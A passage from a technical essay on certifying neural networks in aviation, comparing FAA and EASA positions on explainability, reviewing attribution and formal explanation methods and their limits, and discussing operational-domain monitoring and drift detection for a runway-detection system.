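The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from the same difficulty as EASA but gives explanation a much smaller role. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) observes that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that such explanations are "not readily extendable to AI". The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned item, with further tests of the system and aircraft, and wants industry to gain experience first on functions whose failure would do little harm. It also proposes an industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes, from their inputs and outputs alone. The roadmap lists explainability only as one of several topics that need more research.

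FAA slides on air traffic (2024) do list explainability and transparency among the things teams need to consider when they build and deploy AI, and an FAA research plan includes explainability among the challenges that existing assurance practices don't address. Unlike EASA, however, the FAA sets no objective in its roadmap for applicants to provide explanations.

The agencies also disagree about what kind of evidence matters most. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, the FAA worries that the draft joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasises the development process over evaluating the finished product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, its level of confidence, its sensitivity to changes in the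 input, and the completeness of the data. An applicant can assess all six without explaining how the network works internally.

Sensitivity comes close to explanation all the same. For an input $x$ and a small change $\delta$, it is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

A tester wants this number to stay small. Some saliency maps calculate the same number for each pixel to show where it is large. The FAA's tester could run nearly the same computation to set a limit as EASA's data scientist would run to check whether the network relies on the runway.

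The best precedent for approval without explanation is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that a compact neural network replaces a computationally intensive algorithm, at assurance level D. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved a document describing how this evidence could satisfy its requirements. The summary of the submission mentions no explanation method.

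This case is favourable, however, because the original algorithm can supply a correct answer for almost any input, so engineers can compare the two as often as they like. For the runway network, someone has to label every image, and may get it wrong. If labellers marked the shoulders as runway in both the training and test images, the misplaced corners would count as correct. Flight tests that compared the estimated position with an independent measurement would reveal the mistake if they included a runway with shoulders.

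Testing also becomes expensive as the stakes rise. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each hour and the hours are independent, the chance of $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $p$, a tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

failure-free hours. A limit of one failure in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing, which is feasible. One in 100,000, a common limit for failures that aviation classes as major, takes 300,000. For catastrophic failures the usual limit is one in a billion, which would take three billion hours. All of this assumes that the tests resemble real operations. Simulation makes hours cheap but weakens that assumption.

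Both agencies rely on restricting how a system is used, which reduces the evidence required. EASA excludes the two highest assurance levels for now, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release of the joint standard will cover only levels C and D. Another option is to have a simpler backup system take over when the network's output crosses a limit. The FAA asks why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. For the runway display, the reason may be that a backup that only blanks the screen is safe but useless for landing.

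EASA regards explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system, for approving the system and, later, for correcting errors and investigating accidents. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA still asks for explanation at a level that fits the safety and operational context.

EASA's case for requiring explanations for approval is weakest at low criticality. An advisory function at level D probably doesn't need them if there is a reference algorithm to test it against. At level C, explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test, such as runways with paved shoulders, and the tests then provide the evidence. At the highest levels, three billion hours of testing isn't feasible, but a collection of saliency maps wouldn't provide the missing evidence either.

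The case for explanation is stronger once something has gone wrong. Testing can confirm that the network misplaces corners on wet runways with shoulders, and the operator can stop using it there. But nobody can know which other runways are affected without finding out whether the labels, the missing images or the hidden paint caused the error.

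## Explanation methods for neural networks and how far they can be believed

Finding that cause requires methods that reveal something about what the network computes. EASA warns in Issue 02 that current technology "may not be at a level commensurate with the perspective" opened by some objectives. It doesn't name those objectives, but the ones on explanation methods are obvious candidates. Researchers have tested the best-known methods, and several failed tests that seem easy to pass.

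Cima and colleagues illustrated the methods on EASA's list mostly with networks that detect other aircraft in camera images. They were frank about the methods' weaknesses and recommended several only as sanity checks. Such checks can turn up odd results worth investigating, but a reassuring result proves little.

### Looking at the parts of a network

A convolutional network's first filters work directly on pixels, so engineers can display them as small pictures. Cima and colleagues displayed the 32 first-layer filters of an aircraft detector, each seven pixels square with three colour channels, next to those of an identical untrained network. If a trained network's filters still look like noise, the network may need more training, but tidy filters don't show that training is complete. Deeper layers are much harder to display. In AlexNet, an image network from 2012, one layer has 384 filters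 that each combine 256 channels, so displaying the whole layer would take 98,304 three-by-three grids of numbers. Even that display wouldn't show how the filters act together on a particular image.

Another approach is to generate an image that excites a chosen part of the network. The engineer starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(g(x) - R(x)\big)$$

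where $g$ is the value to maximise, such as the helicopter score, and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images. The result can expose a dependence that nobody suspected, such as a manufacturer's logo that raises the helicopter score. But the problem has many solutions, and different settings can produce quite different pictures. Cima and colleagues warn that researchers usually publish the ones that are easiest to interpret.

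A simpler method is to search a collection of real images for those that produce the highest value of $g$. The search finds only what the collection contains, so without a photograph of a straight canal, it can't reveal that canals get a high runway score. Cima and colleagues add that ordinary testing should already have caught any errors found this way.

One of their own examples shows how easily a plausible explanation can be mistaken for evidence. An aircraft detector classified a traffic cone as a helicopter. This may well be because its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. An engineer could test this explanation by painting over that part in pictures of R66s and checking whether the helicopter score falls.

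### Scoring the parts of an input

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. The fastest uses the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. To explain why the runway network put a corner where it did, an engineer would:

1. run the image through the network and pick one output, such as the corner's horizontal position $c$
2. run backpropagation, the procedure that calculates slopes during training, but continue it down to the pixels and leave the weights alone
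3. draw a map in which the brightness of pixel $i$ is $s_i = \left|\partial c/\partial x_i\right|$.

A bright pixel is one where a slight change in the image would move the corner a lot.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't need access to the weights. It approximates the network near one input with a linear model, which is easy to read. For an image, the steps are:

1. Divide the image into patches of connected pixels, called superpixels.
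2. Make many copies and grey out a random selection of patches in each. Let $z_{kj}$ be 1 if copy $k$ keeps patch $j$, and 0 otherwise.
3. Run the network on every copy $x_k$.
4. Find the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k \Big(f(x_k) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{kj}\Big)^2$$

while allowing only a small number of non-zero $w_j$. The factor $\pi_k$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A large positive $w_j$ means that the output tended to be higher when patch $j$ was visible. The engineer has to choose the patches, the grey and the definition of resemblance, and each choice can change the result.

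Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in a set $S$ keep their actual values and the others take values from a baseline, such as typical traffic. With $n$ inputs in a set $N$, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

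This is the average change when input $i$ joins the others, over every possible order of joining. Suppose the conflict adviser gives a conflict an urgency of 0.9. The baseline urgency is 0, the aircraft's actual speed alone raises it to 0.1, and its actual heading alone raises it to 0.3. Speed then contributes $\tfrac12(0.1-0)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.3)=0.35$ and heading contributes 0.55, for a total of 0.9. With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets, so programs in the SHAP family estimate the values rather than compute them exactly. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does.

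These methods can contradict each other even on a function with one input. Take

$$f(x) = 1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

where $x$ is the contrast of the runway markings and $f$ is the runway score. The score rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would leave the markings dark, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 moved the score from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients, a method that researchers designed partly for this problem, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline $\bar x$ to $x$:

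$$(x-\bar x)\int_0^1 f'\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the result is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The Shapley value with the same baseline is also 1. From a baseline of 1.5, both are 0. These values are all calculated correctly. A slight change in contrast at $x=2$ has no effect on the score, but removing the markings altogether would destroy it. An engineer who reads any one of the values as the "importance" of the markings will get one of those facts wrong.

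A similar misreading occurs in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*. Its simulated aircraft crosses a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square and must avoid a circular no-fly zone in the middle. The network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. At each step, the experimenters calculated the gradient of the network's highest action value with respect to these inputs. The zone's coordinates scored highest when the aircraft was near the zone, and the paper interprets this as a focus on safety.

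But the zone never moved during training. Training adjusts the weights on a constant input much as it adjusts a constant offset, so the network could not learn how to respond to a different zone. The gradient therefore describes the effect of a change that was absent from the data. A much better test would be to move the zone and check whether the aircraft still avoids it.

### Maps that outlast the network

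In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues checked whether saliency maps depend on the trained network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used Inception v3, a large image network, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

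The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to get a cleaner picture, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost at once, but someone looking at the pictures would have missed this because the outline of a bird stayed visible even after the experimenters had randomised many layers.

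Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. An edge detector would highlight the edges of a runway, and guided backpropagation might do the same on a network that had learned nothing. A map that highlights those edges, as a certifier would hope, therefore may not show that the runway network has learned anything.

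*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* objects that the results depend on the task and the data. Its experiments used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. This weakens the case for banning a particular method, but not the case for testing, and an applicant would do best to run the checks on its own images, including taxiways, hangars and roads. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors (2023)* applies both tests to networks that locate objects, which are closer to the runway network than ordinary classifiers are.

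Passing a sanity check shows only that a saliency map depends on the network's weights. The map can still highlight the wrong pixels, and as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges, nobody generally knows what the correct map would be.

### When methods disagree

Without a correct map to compare against, an engineer may try several methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable.

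Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position on both lists. On images, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001 across all pixels. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, measured on larger patches, was 0.90.

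The study can't show that patches solve the problem, because LIME and KernelSHAP also work in much the same way, and the effect of the patches can't be separated from that similarity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles (2025)* supports this caution with a formal proof that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two such methods may therefore reflect their shared assumptions rather than anything about the network.

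The function with the flat top shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. But in a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed that participants faced with disagreement either picked a method by an arbitrary rule, such as personal preference, or didn't know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem (2023)* proposes training the network so that the methods agree more. That could make the explanations more convenient to use, but it would also remove a warning sign, so certifiers should not give credit for agreement that an applicant trained into the network.

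### What attributions can't settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a deeper limitation of some popular methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have had on its own.

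The easiest case to follow has one input and one baseline point. Completeness then forces the score to be

$$\phi = f(x)-f(\bar x)$$

which depends on the function at two points and on nothing in between or beyond. Suppose one version of the adviser becomes more likely to propose a turn as speed rises above its present value, and another becomes less likely. If the two versions agree at the present speed and at the baseline, speed gets the same score in both. Nobody can tell from the score which version is on the controller's desk.

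Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to use the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "this input affects the output nearby" and "it doesn't". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the effect when it exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. In the worst case over all models that fit the hypotheses,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

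which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models is rich enough to contain certain simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

A worst-case result may not describe typical models, because training might never produce the models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a very simple family of functions, $ax^n-x$ with random $a$, and proved that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and tried to infer from the scores which way to change an input, and whether the output depended on it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. The gradient and LIME could do better on simple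 tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. Each image input was a single pixel, which seldom affects the output much, so the image result is weaker evidence against maps that score whole patches.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then run the model many times. Examples include plotting the adviser's proposals against one aircraft's speed, or painting over a hangar in an image to see whether the predicted runway corners move. Anyone with access to the network can run such experiments, so attribution is most useful for choosing which ones to run.

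### Changing the input fairly

Experiments that alter the input can also be hard to interpret. If an engineer covers part of the runway with a grey rectangle, the network receives an image unlike any it trained on. A large shift in the predicted runway corner might then come from the missing markings or from the rectangle itself.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)* accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The attribution scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and changes of that kind must have appeared in the model's training. According to the paper, gradient methods violate the first condition, because a slope at one point doesn't predict the effect of a larger change, and methods that cover or replace inputs violate the second. Its solution is to include masked inputs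 in training. For the runway network, an easier partial solution would be to use realistic changes, such as worn paint, snow or a different hangar.

The same weakness affects attempts to grade attribution methods. A common measure, faithfulness correlation, removes inputs step by step and compares the change in the output with the attribution scores. *NObSP* (2026) cautions that no such measure is neutral between types of attribution. Removing single pixels, for instance, is a poor test of a method that highlights whole regions. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found a related fault in tests of whether explanations stay the same for similar inputs. If the network's output changes between the two inputs, the explanation should change too, and a test that ignores this measures the network's weakness instead of the method's.

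The most recent results on accuracy aren't encouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method (2026)* compared attributions with the effects of direct interventions on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects for a linear model and 0.28 for a small neural network, and the higher of these accounts for only about 8% of the variation. SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effects for either model, while the linear model's own weights did, with a correlation of 0.41. The numbers don't transfer directly to runway images because the study used language features, but they show that a statistically significant correlation can be far too weak to rely on.

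Another limit would remain even with better algorithms. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning they largely move together. Suppose one version of the conflict adviser depends more on the distance between the aircraft, and another, equally accurate version depends more on the time until they are closest. A faithful ranking has to put distance first for one version and time first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't leave the order open. The paper proposes averaging attributions over several models, which makes them more stable but leaves inputs that move together unranked relative to each other.

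Averaging explanations over ten networks helps a scientist who wants to know what matters in the data. An aviation applicant has one frozen network, and an average over ten others wouldn't describe it. For certification, faithfulness to that network should come first. A drawback is that an explanation may no longer hold after retraining, even if the new version is just as accurate.

An applicant documenting its explanation methods under objective EXP-03 should therefore write more than "We used SHAP." *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* concludes that every method of this type depends on choices such as the baseline, the path or the way of perturbing the input, and that these should be reported with the map. For the flat-topped function, a reader could not interpret the difference between 0 and 1 without knowing the baseline.

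### Explanations with a proof

Formal methods replace the sample of altered inputs with a proof that covers infinitely many. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, divide the pixels of an image into an explanation $A$ and the remaining pixels $B$. The guarantee is that for every altered image $x'$,

$$x'_A=x_A \ \text{ and } \ \lVert x'_B-x_B\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |f(x')-f(x)|\le\delta$$

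If the pixels in $A$ stay fixed and each of the others changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the output changes by at most $\delta$. The engineer chooses both limits.

VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time and tries to prove that each can vary, along with all those already in $B$, without breaking the limit on the output. If the proof succeeds, the pixel joins $B$. Otherwise it joins $A$, and the program keeps the altered image that broke the limit. Wu and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds as long as the underlying prover never accepts a false statement. If the prover can also settle every case, no pixel in $A$ is superfluous.

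For example, let $f=0.4a+0.3b+0.05c$ be a function of three pixels, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. If the pixels are allowed to vary one after another in the order $c$, $b$, $a$, the largest possible change in $f$ rises from 0.005 to 0.035 to 0.075. Only the last value exceeds $\delta$, so the explanation is $a$. In the order $a$, $b$, $c$, pixel $a$ can vary alone (0.04), but $b$ can't vary with it (0.07), while $c$ can (0.045), so the explanation is $b$. Both explanations are correct and neither can be any smaller, so VeriX doesn't identify a unique set of pixels behind an output. In practice, it starts with the pixels that affect the output least, which usually gives smaller explanations.

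Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on an aircraft-taxiing network. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, software crops the picture and shrinks it to 27 by 54 greyscale pixels, and the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the explanations mostly contained the centreline and a more distant line. Some also included plain pavement at the bottom of the picture. The researchers' explanation is that the network has to detect where the line is absent as well as where it is present, which an ordinary saliency map could easily miss.

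The proof requires the pixels in $A$ to stay fixed, but a cloud dims the whole picture, including those pixels. The guarantee therefore does not cover a modest change of brightness with the weather, although they suggest that it does. To cover clouds, an engineer would have to prove a separate statement about changing all the pixels together. The 5% limit also excludes wet reflections, shadows and anything else that alters the picture strongly.

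Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also difficult. In one digit example, every pixel counted as irrelevant at $\varepsilon = 1\%$, which left no explanation. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the explanation includes almost every pixel.

The biggest obstacle is scale. VeriX took an average of 854 seconds for an image of a traffic sign and 175 seconds for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, or about 0.22 seconds per pixel for the digits. At that speed, an image of 512 by 512 pixels would take 16 hours, and a larger network would slow down every step. For the usual type of network, each check is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A rougher prover cut the time for digits to 106 seconds, but the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331. The guarantee still held, though the explanations contained pixels that might not matter.

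For comparison, Wu and colleagues tested Anchors, a faster method that selects patches meant to be almost sufficient for the output. They replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images, 1,000 times per explanation. The output stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. These replacements are far more drastic than the small changes VeriX covers, so the test doesn't compare the two methods fairly. But it does show that patches meant to be almost sufficient may be far from it when nobody has proved that they are.

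### Models that people can read

The alternative is to choose a model that doesn't need a separate explanation, such as a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the conflict adviser used a tree with five questions on each path, it would have at most 32 paths, and a group of controllers could review every one as a written rule. This would restore much of the traceability that EASA loses with neural networks. With 20 questions on each path, there could be more than a million rules, too many for the controllers to review.

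Cima and colleagues set readable models aside because they assumed that simpler models couldn't perform well enough in the applications they had in mind. That assumption is reasonable for finding runways in camera images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own and an engineer would learn nothing from reading a rule about one. It is weaker for the conflict adviser, whose inputs are quantities that controllers already use. An applicant should at least have to train a small decision tree or rule set and show how much worse it performs. Cima and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who recommends readable models over opaque ones when the stakes are high.

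Some designs fall in between. Prototype networks compare an input with typical examples learned in training. An engineer can inspect the examples, but a neural network still determines which of them an image resembles, and that part is hard to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers (2025)* presents an image network designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps changed strongly when the experimenters randomised its weights, so it passed the check that guided backpropagation failed. The maps can help an engineer find the patches that mattered, but they may not show what the network detected in them.

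Language models seem to offer the most readable explanations, since a user can ask for reasons. EASA intends to cover language models in its roadmap, but Issue 02 does not cover them yet. A stated reason is more text from the same model, and nothing in how the model produces text guarantees that the reason matches the computation behind its advice. If a spoken assistant recommends turning A "because B is climbing", an engineer can repeat the case with B in level flight. If the recommendation doesn't change, the climb wasn't necessary for it. Until someone has run such tests across many cases, even a sensible-sounding reason is weak evidence about the model.

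### How the methods measure up to EASA's goals

EASA wants explanations to strengthen the link between input and output, help detect residual bias and help show that there are no unintended behaviours. The methods differ most in how they link input to output.

| Methods | Input-output link | Residual bias | Absence of unintended behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter displays, generated images and image searches | Weak, because they don't account for a particular output | Can reveal a suspicious pattern | Can supply a counterexample |
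| Gradient maps, LIME and Shapley values | Moderate at best, and only after tests on the network concerned | Can suggest what to investigate, but can't clear the network | Can supply a counterexample |
| Realistic changes to the input | Strong for the changes tested | Strong if someone already suspects the cause | Limited to the changes tested |
| VeriX | Proved for one image and small changes | Can show that an output doesn't depend on small changes to the background | Proved only within the same limits |
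| Small readable models | Strong | Strong if the inputs have a clear meaning | Feasible if people can review every rule |
| Reasons stated by a language model | Weak without further tests | Weak | Weak |

Even an unreliable method can be worth using to detect bias, because a false alarm takes only some engineering time to check. Cima and colleagues mention a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of snow in the picture, an error that a saliency map was enough to expose. They recommend treating such methods as statistical tests of whether the network uses its data in ways that don't fit the intended operating conditions. Engineers would then look for evidence against a fault, not just attractive pictures. The search should include randomly chosen images, because people who pick their own examples tend to find what they expect.

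Suppose an engineer looks for unintended behaviours by inspecting maps for 500 randomly chosen approaches and finds none. At 95% confidence, such a behaviour could still occur in up to about 3 in 500 approaches, or 0.6%, by the same calculation used for failure-free test hours. This limit assumes that the map would reveal the behaviour every time it occurred, which the experiments on faithfulness give little reason to believe.

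## Monitoring whether the system is inside its tested conditions

An applicant can't rule out every unintended behaviour before approval, but it can check in service whether the system is still working in the conditions its tests covered. For the runway network, the operational design domain (ODD) defines those conditions. In EXP-05, EASA asks for the system to be able to monitor whether its inputs lie within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". In EXP-06, it asks for the same kind of monitoring for outputs, which should stay within the performance boundaries specified for the AI/ML constituent.

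EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance for either objective, but its runway use case lists some monitoring functions. Separate functions check the camera, the characteristics of the image and the internal health of the system. Another determines whether to enable the output, and another signals when the pilot should abandon the landing. EASA leaves it to the applicant to decide how to check an image.

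### One image through the monitor

Some checks don't need the image. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather and a geofence (a permitted area on the map) among the possible parameters of an ODD, and give operation between 10 am and 2 pm as an example of a constraint. The aircraft can check several of these with its clock, altimeter and satellite receiver before the camera takes a picture.

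For the next checks, Cima and colleagues suggest measuring the image itself: its brightness, its contrast (the standard deviation of the grey values) and its entropy, which is low when an image has little texture. Suppose the ODD of the runway network allows a brightness of 80 to 180 and a contrast of 20 to 80, for pixel values from 0 to 255. An image from a hazy approach has a brightness of 160 and a contrast of 35, so it passes both checks.

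The software should take these measurements before it corrects the image. If it first brightens a dark picture to the normal level, the picture will pass the brightness check, but as Cima and colleagues point out, it may contain less information than one taken in good light.

Range checks also miss unusual combinations. In the training images, suppose that brighter pictures usually have more contrast too, because sunlight produces both. Haze makes a picture bright but flat. The Mahalanobis distance $D$ picks this up by measuring how far an image lies from the average, allowing for how the measurements normally vary together:

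$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $h$ is the list of measurements for this image, $\mu$ is the list of their averages over the training images, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together.

Say the averages are 130 for brightness and 50 for contrast, with standard deviations of 20 and 10 and a correlation of 0.8. The hazy image is 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below in contrast, so

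$$D^2=\frac{1.5^2+1.5^2+2(0.8)(1.5)(1.5)}{1-0.8^2}=22.5$$

An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measurements would score only 2.5. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$, so a threshold of 9.21 flags 1% of ordinary images. The hazy image scores far above this threshold, so the monitor flags it.

Two measurements describe little of an image, but a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and many statistical tests work badly with that many. Designers therefore compress the image first, either by taking the values inside the runway network just before its output or by training an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short code and tries to rebuild the image from it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. With 128 internal values, $\Sigma$ has 8,256 distinct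 entries to estimate, and the designer can no longer safely assume that the values are normally distributed. The designer would do better to run the monitor on images from inside the ODD that were not used to build it, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed.

For its runway use case, EASA names another method, ODIN, as a check on whether the data sets are complete. ODIN changes the image slightly to raise the score of the class the network already ranks highest. That score tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Because ODIN needs class scores, it suits the network's decision on whether there is a runway better than its estimates of the runway's corner positions.

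### What an input score can't guarantee

Compressing the images can hide problems from the monitor. Cima and colleagues explain that if the compressed data don't follow the expected distribution, the original images don't either, but the compressed data can follow it even when the images don't. For example, a monitor that uses only brightness and contrast can't distinguish a runway from a straight canal with the same values. A flag is therefore some evidence of a problem, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

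A limit remains even for a monitor that uses every pixel. Let $P$ be the distribution of images inside the ODD and $Q$ the distribution of some set of outside conditions, such as fog. Whatever algorithm the monitor uses, it ends up flagging some set of images $A$. Its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$, its detection rate is $Q(A)$, and

$$Q(A)-P(A)\;\le\;\max_{B}\,\big(Q(B)-P(B)\big)$$

where $B$ ranges over all possible sets of images. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 1 if they don't overlap and 0 if they are identical. If light fog and permitted haze overlap so much that the distance is 0.6, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect at most 61% of the foggy images. Better software can't improve on that, though another sensor might.

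The designer also doesn't know $Q$, because training images show only normal conditions and nobody can collect examples of every abnormal one. A detection rate of 95% therefore applies only to the outside images used to measure it. For example, a monitor that detects 95% of foggy images may miss most images with smoke. An applicant that reports a detection rate should say which conditions it tested.

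Valentin (2022) uses an aircraft on a runway as the example in his master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*. He notes that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar images scores that overlap significantly. It is also unclear how to classify new combinations of familiar conditions. If the training images include snowy runways at noon and dry runways at dusk, a snowy runway at dusk might count as outside the distribution even if the network handles it well. Valentin proposes leaving random combinations out of the training data and then testing the network on them. He suggests a similar test for feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar images nearly the same internal values as familiar ones, so a monitor that reads those values would not detect anything unusual.

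The network can also be wrong while it is inside the ODD. In the earlier example, it placed the runway's corners at the outer edges of the paved shoulders. If the training set contained no shoulders, an input monitor might flag the image. If it contained many shoulders that people had labelled as runway, the monitor would treat the image as normal and raise no alert, even though the display was off by 600 metres.

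### Drift takes many flights

EXP-05 covers distribution as well as range, and a single image doesn't have a distribution. The monitor can score how unusual each image is under the expected distribution, but images that are ordinary individually can still depart from that distribution as a group.

Suppose the ODD assumes haze on 5% of approaches. A single hazy approach is well within the ODD. If an airline then records haze on 12 of its next 100 approaches, the chance of seeing 12 or more under the original assumption is only about 0.4%, provided the approaches are independent. This drift raises the network's average error because hazy images are harder and now make up a larger share of its inputs.

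It is optimistic to assume that approaches are independent, since twelve hazy ones may all come from one week of haze at one airport. Analysts also have to count approaches, not images. A two-minute approach at ten images a second produces 1,200 pictures of the same runway in the same weather, not 1,200 random draws from the ODD. A monitor that compared those pictures with the full training distribution would find a mismatch on almost every flight.

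The distribution part of EXP-05 is therefore best read as two jobs. The aircraft scores each image, and the applicant uses the recorded monitor outputs to look for drift across the fleet. EASA's wording, which is about designing the system "with the ability to monitor", doesn't separate them. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA advises authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and falling performance after deployment, but it doesn't suggest a window, a test or a threshold.

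### Checking outputs without the right answer

EXP-06 has a similar problem with averages. The performance that learning assurance establishes is a bound of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(y(x),f(x))\big] < E + \varepsilon$$

where $y(x)$ is the right answer for image $x$, $f(x)$ is the network's output, $m$ measures the error, $E$ is the average error found in development and $\varepsilon$ allows for unseen data. One output can't satisfy or break a bound on an average. In flight, the system also doesn't know $y(x)$. If it did, it wouldn't need the network. Designers have to settle for signs that an output is implausible.

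One option is a second sensor. EASA suggests comparing the runway system's outputs with satellite navigation and, where available, the radio beams of an instrument landing system, to find differences that the precision of those systems doesn't explain. If the camera's distance has a standard error $\sigma_c$ and the satellite distance $\sigma_s$, and their errors are independent, the monitor can raise a flag when

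$$|d_c-d_s| > k\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

With errors of 60 and 10 metres, the square root is about 61 metres. The misplaced corners gave a distance of 1,800 metres when the true distance was 2,400. That 600-metre difference is nearly ten times the square root, so the check would catch it with any sensible $k$. But the check can't be used when interference blocks satellite navigation, which is when the pilot would most want the camera.

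Designers can also check whether outputs are consistent over time. On the runway with shoulders, the system mistakes a 60-metre width for 45 metres, so every estimate is three quarters of the true distance. A check for sudden jumps misses this error because the estimates shrink smoothly as the aircraft approaches. Comparing the estimates with the aircraft's speed can reveal it, because at 40 metres a second the estimated distance falls by only 30 metres a second. But an error of one pixel in the runway's width changes the estimate by about 44 metres at this range, so the monitor needs many seconds of images to distinguish the discrepancy of 10 metres a second from measurement noise.

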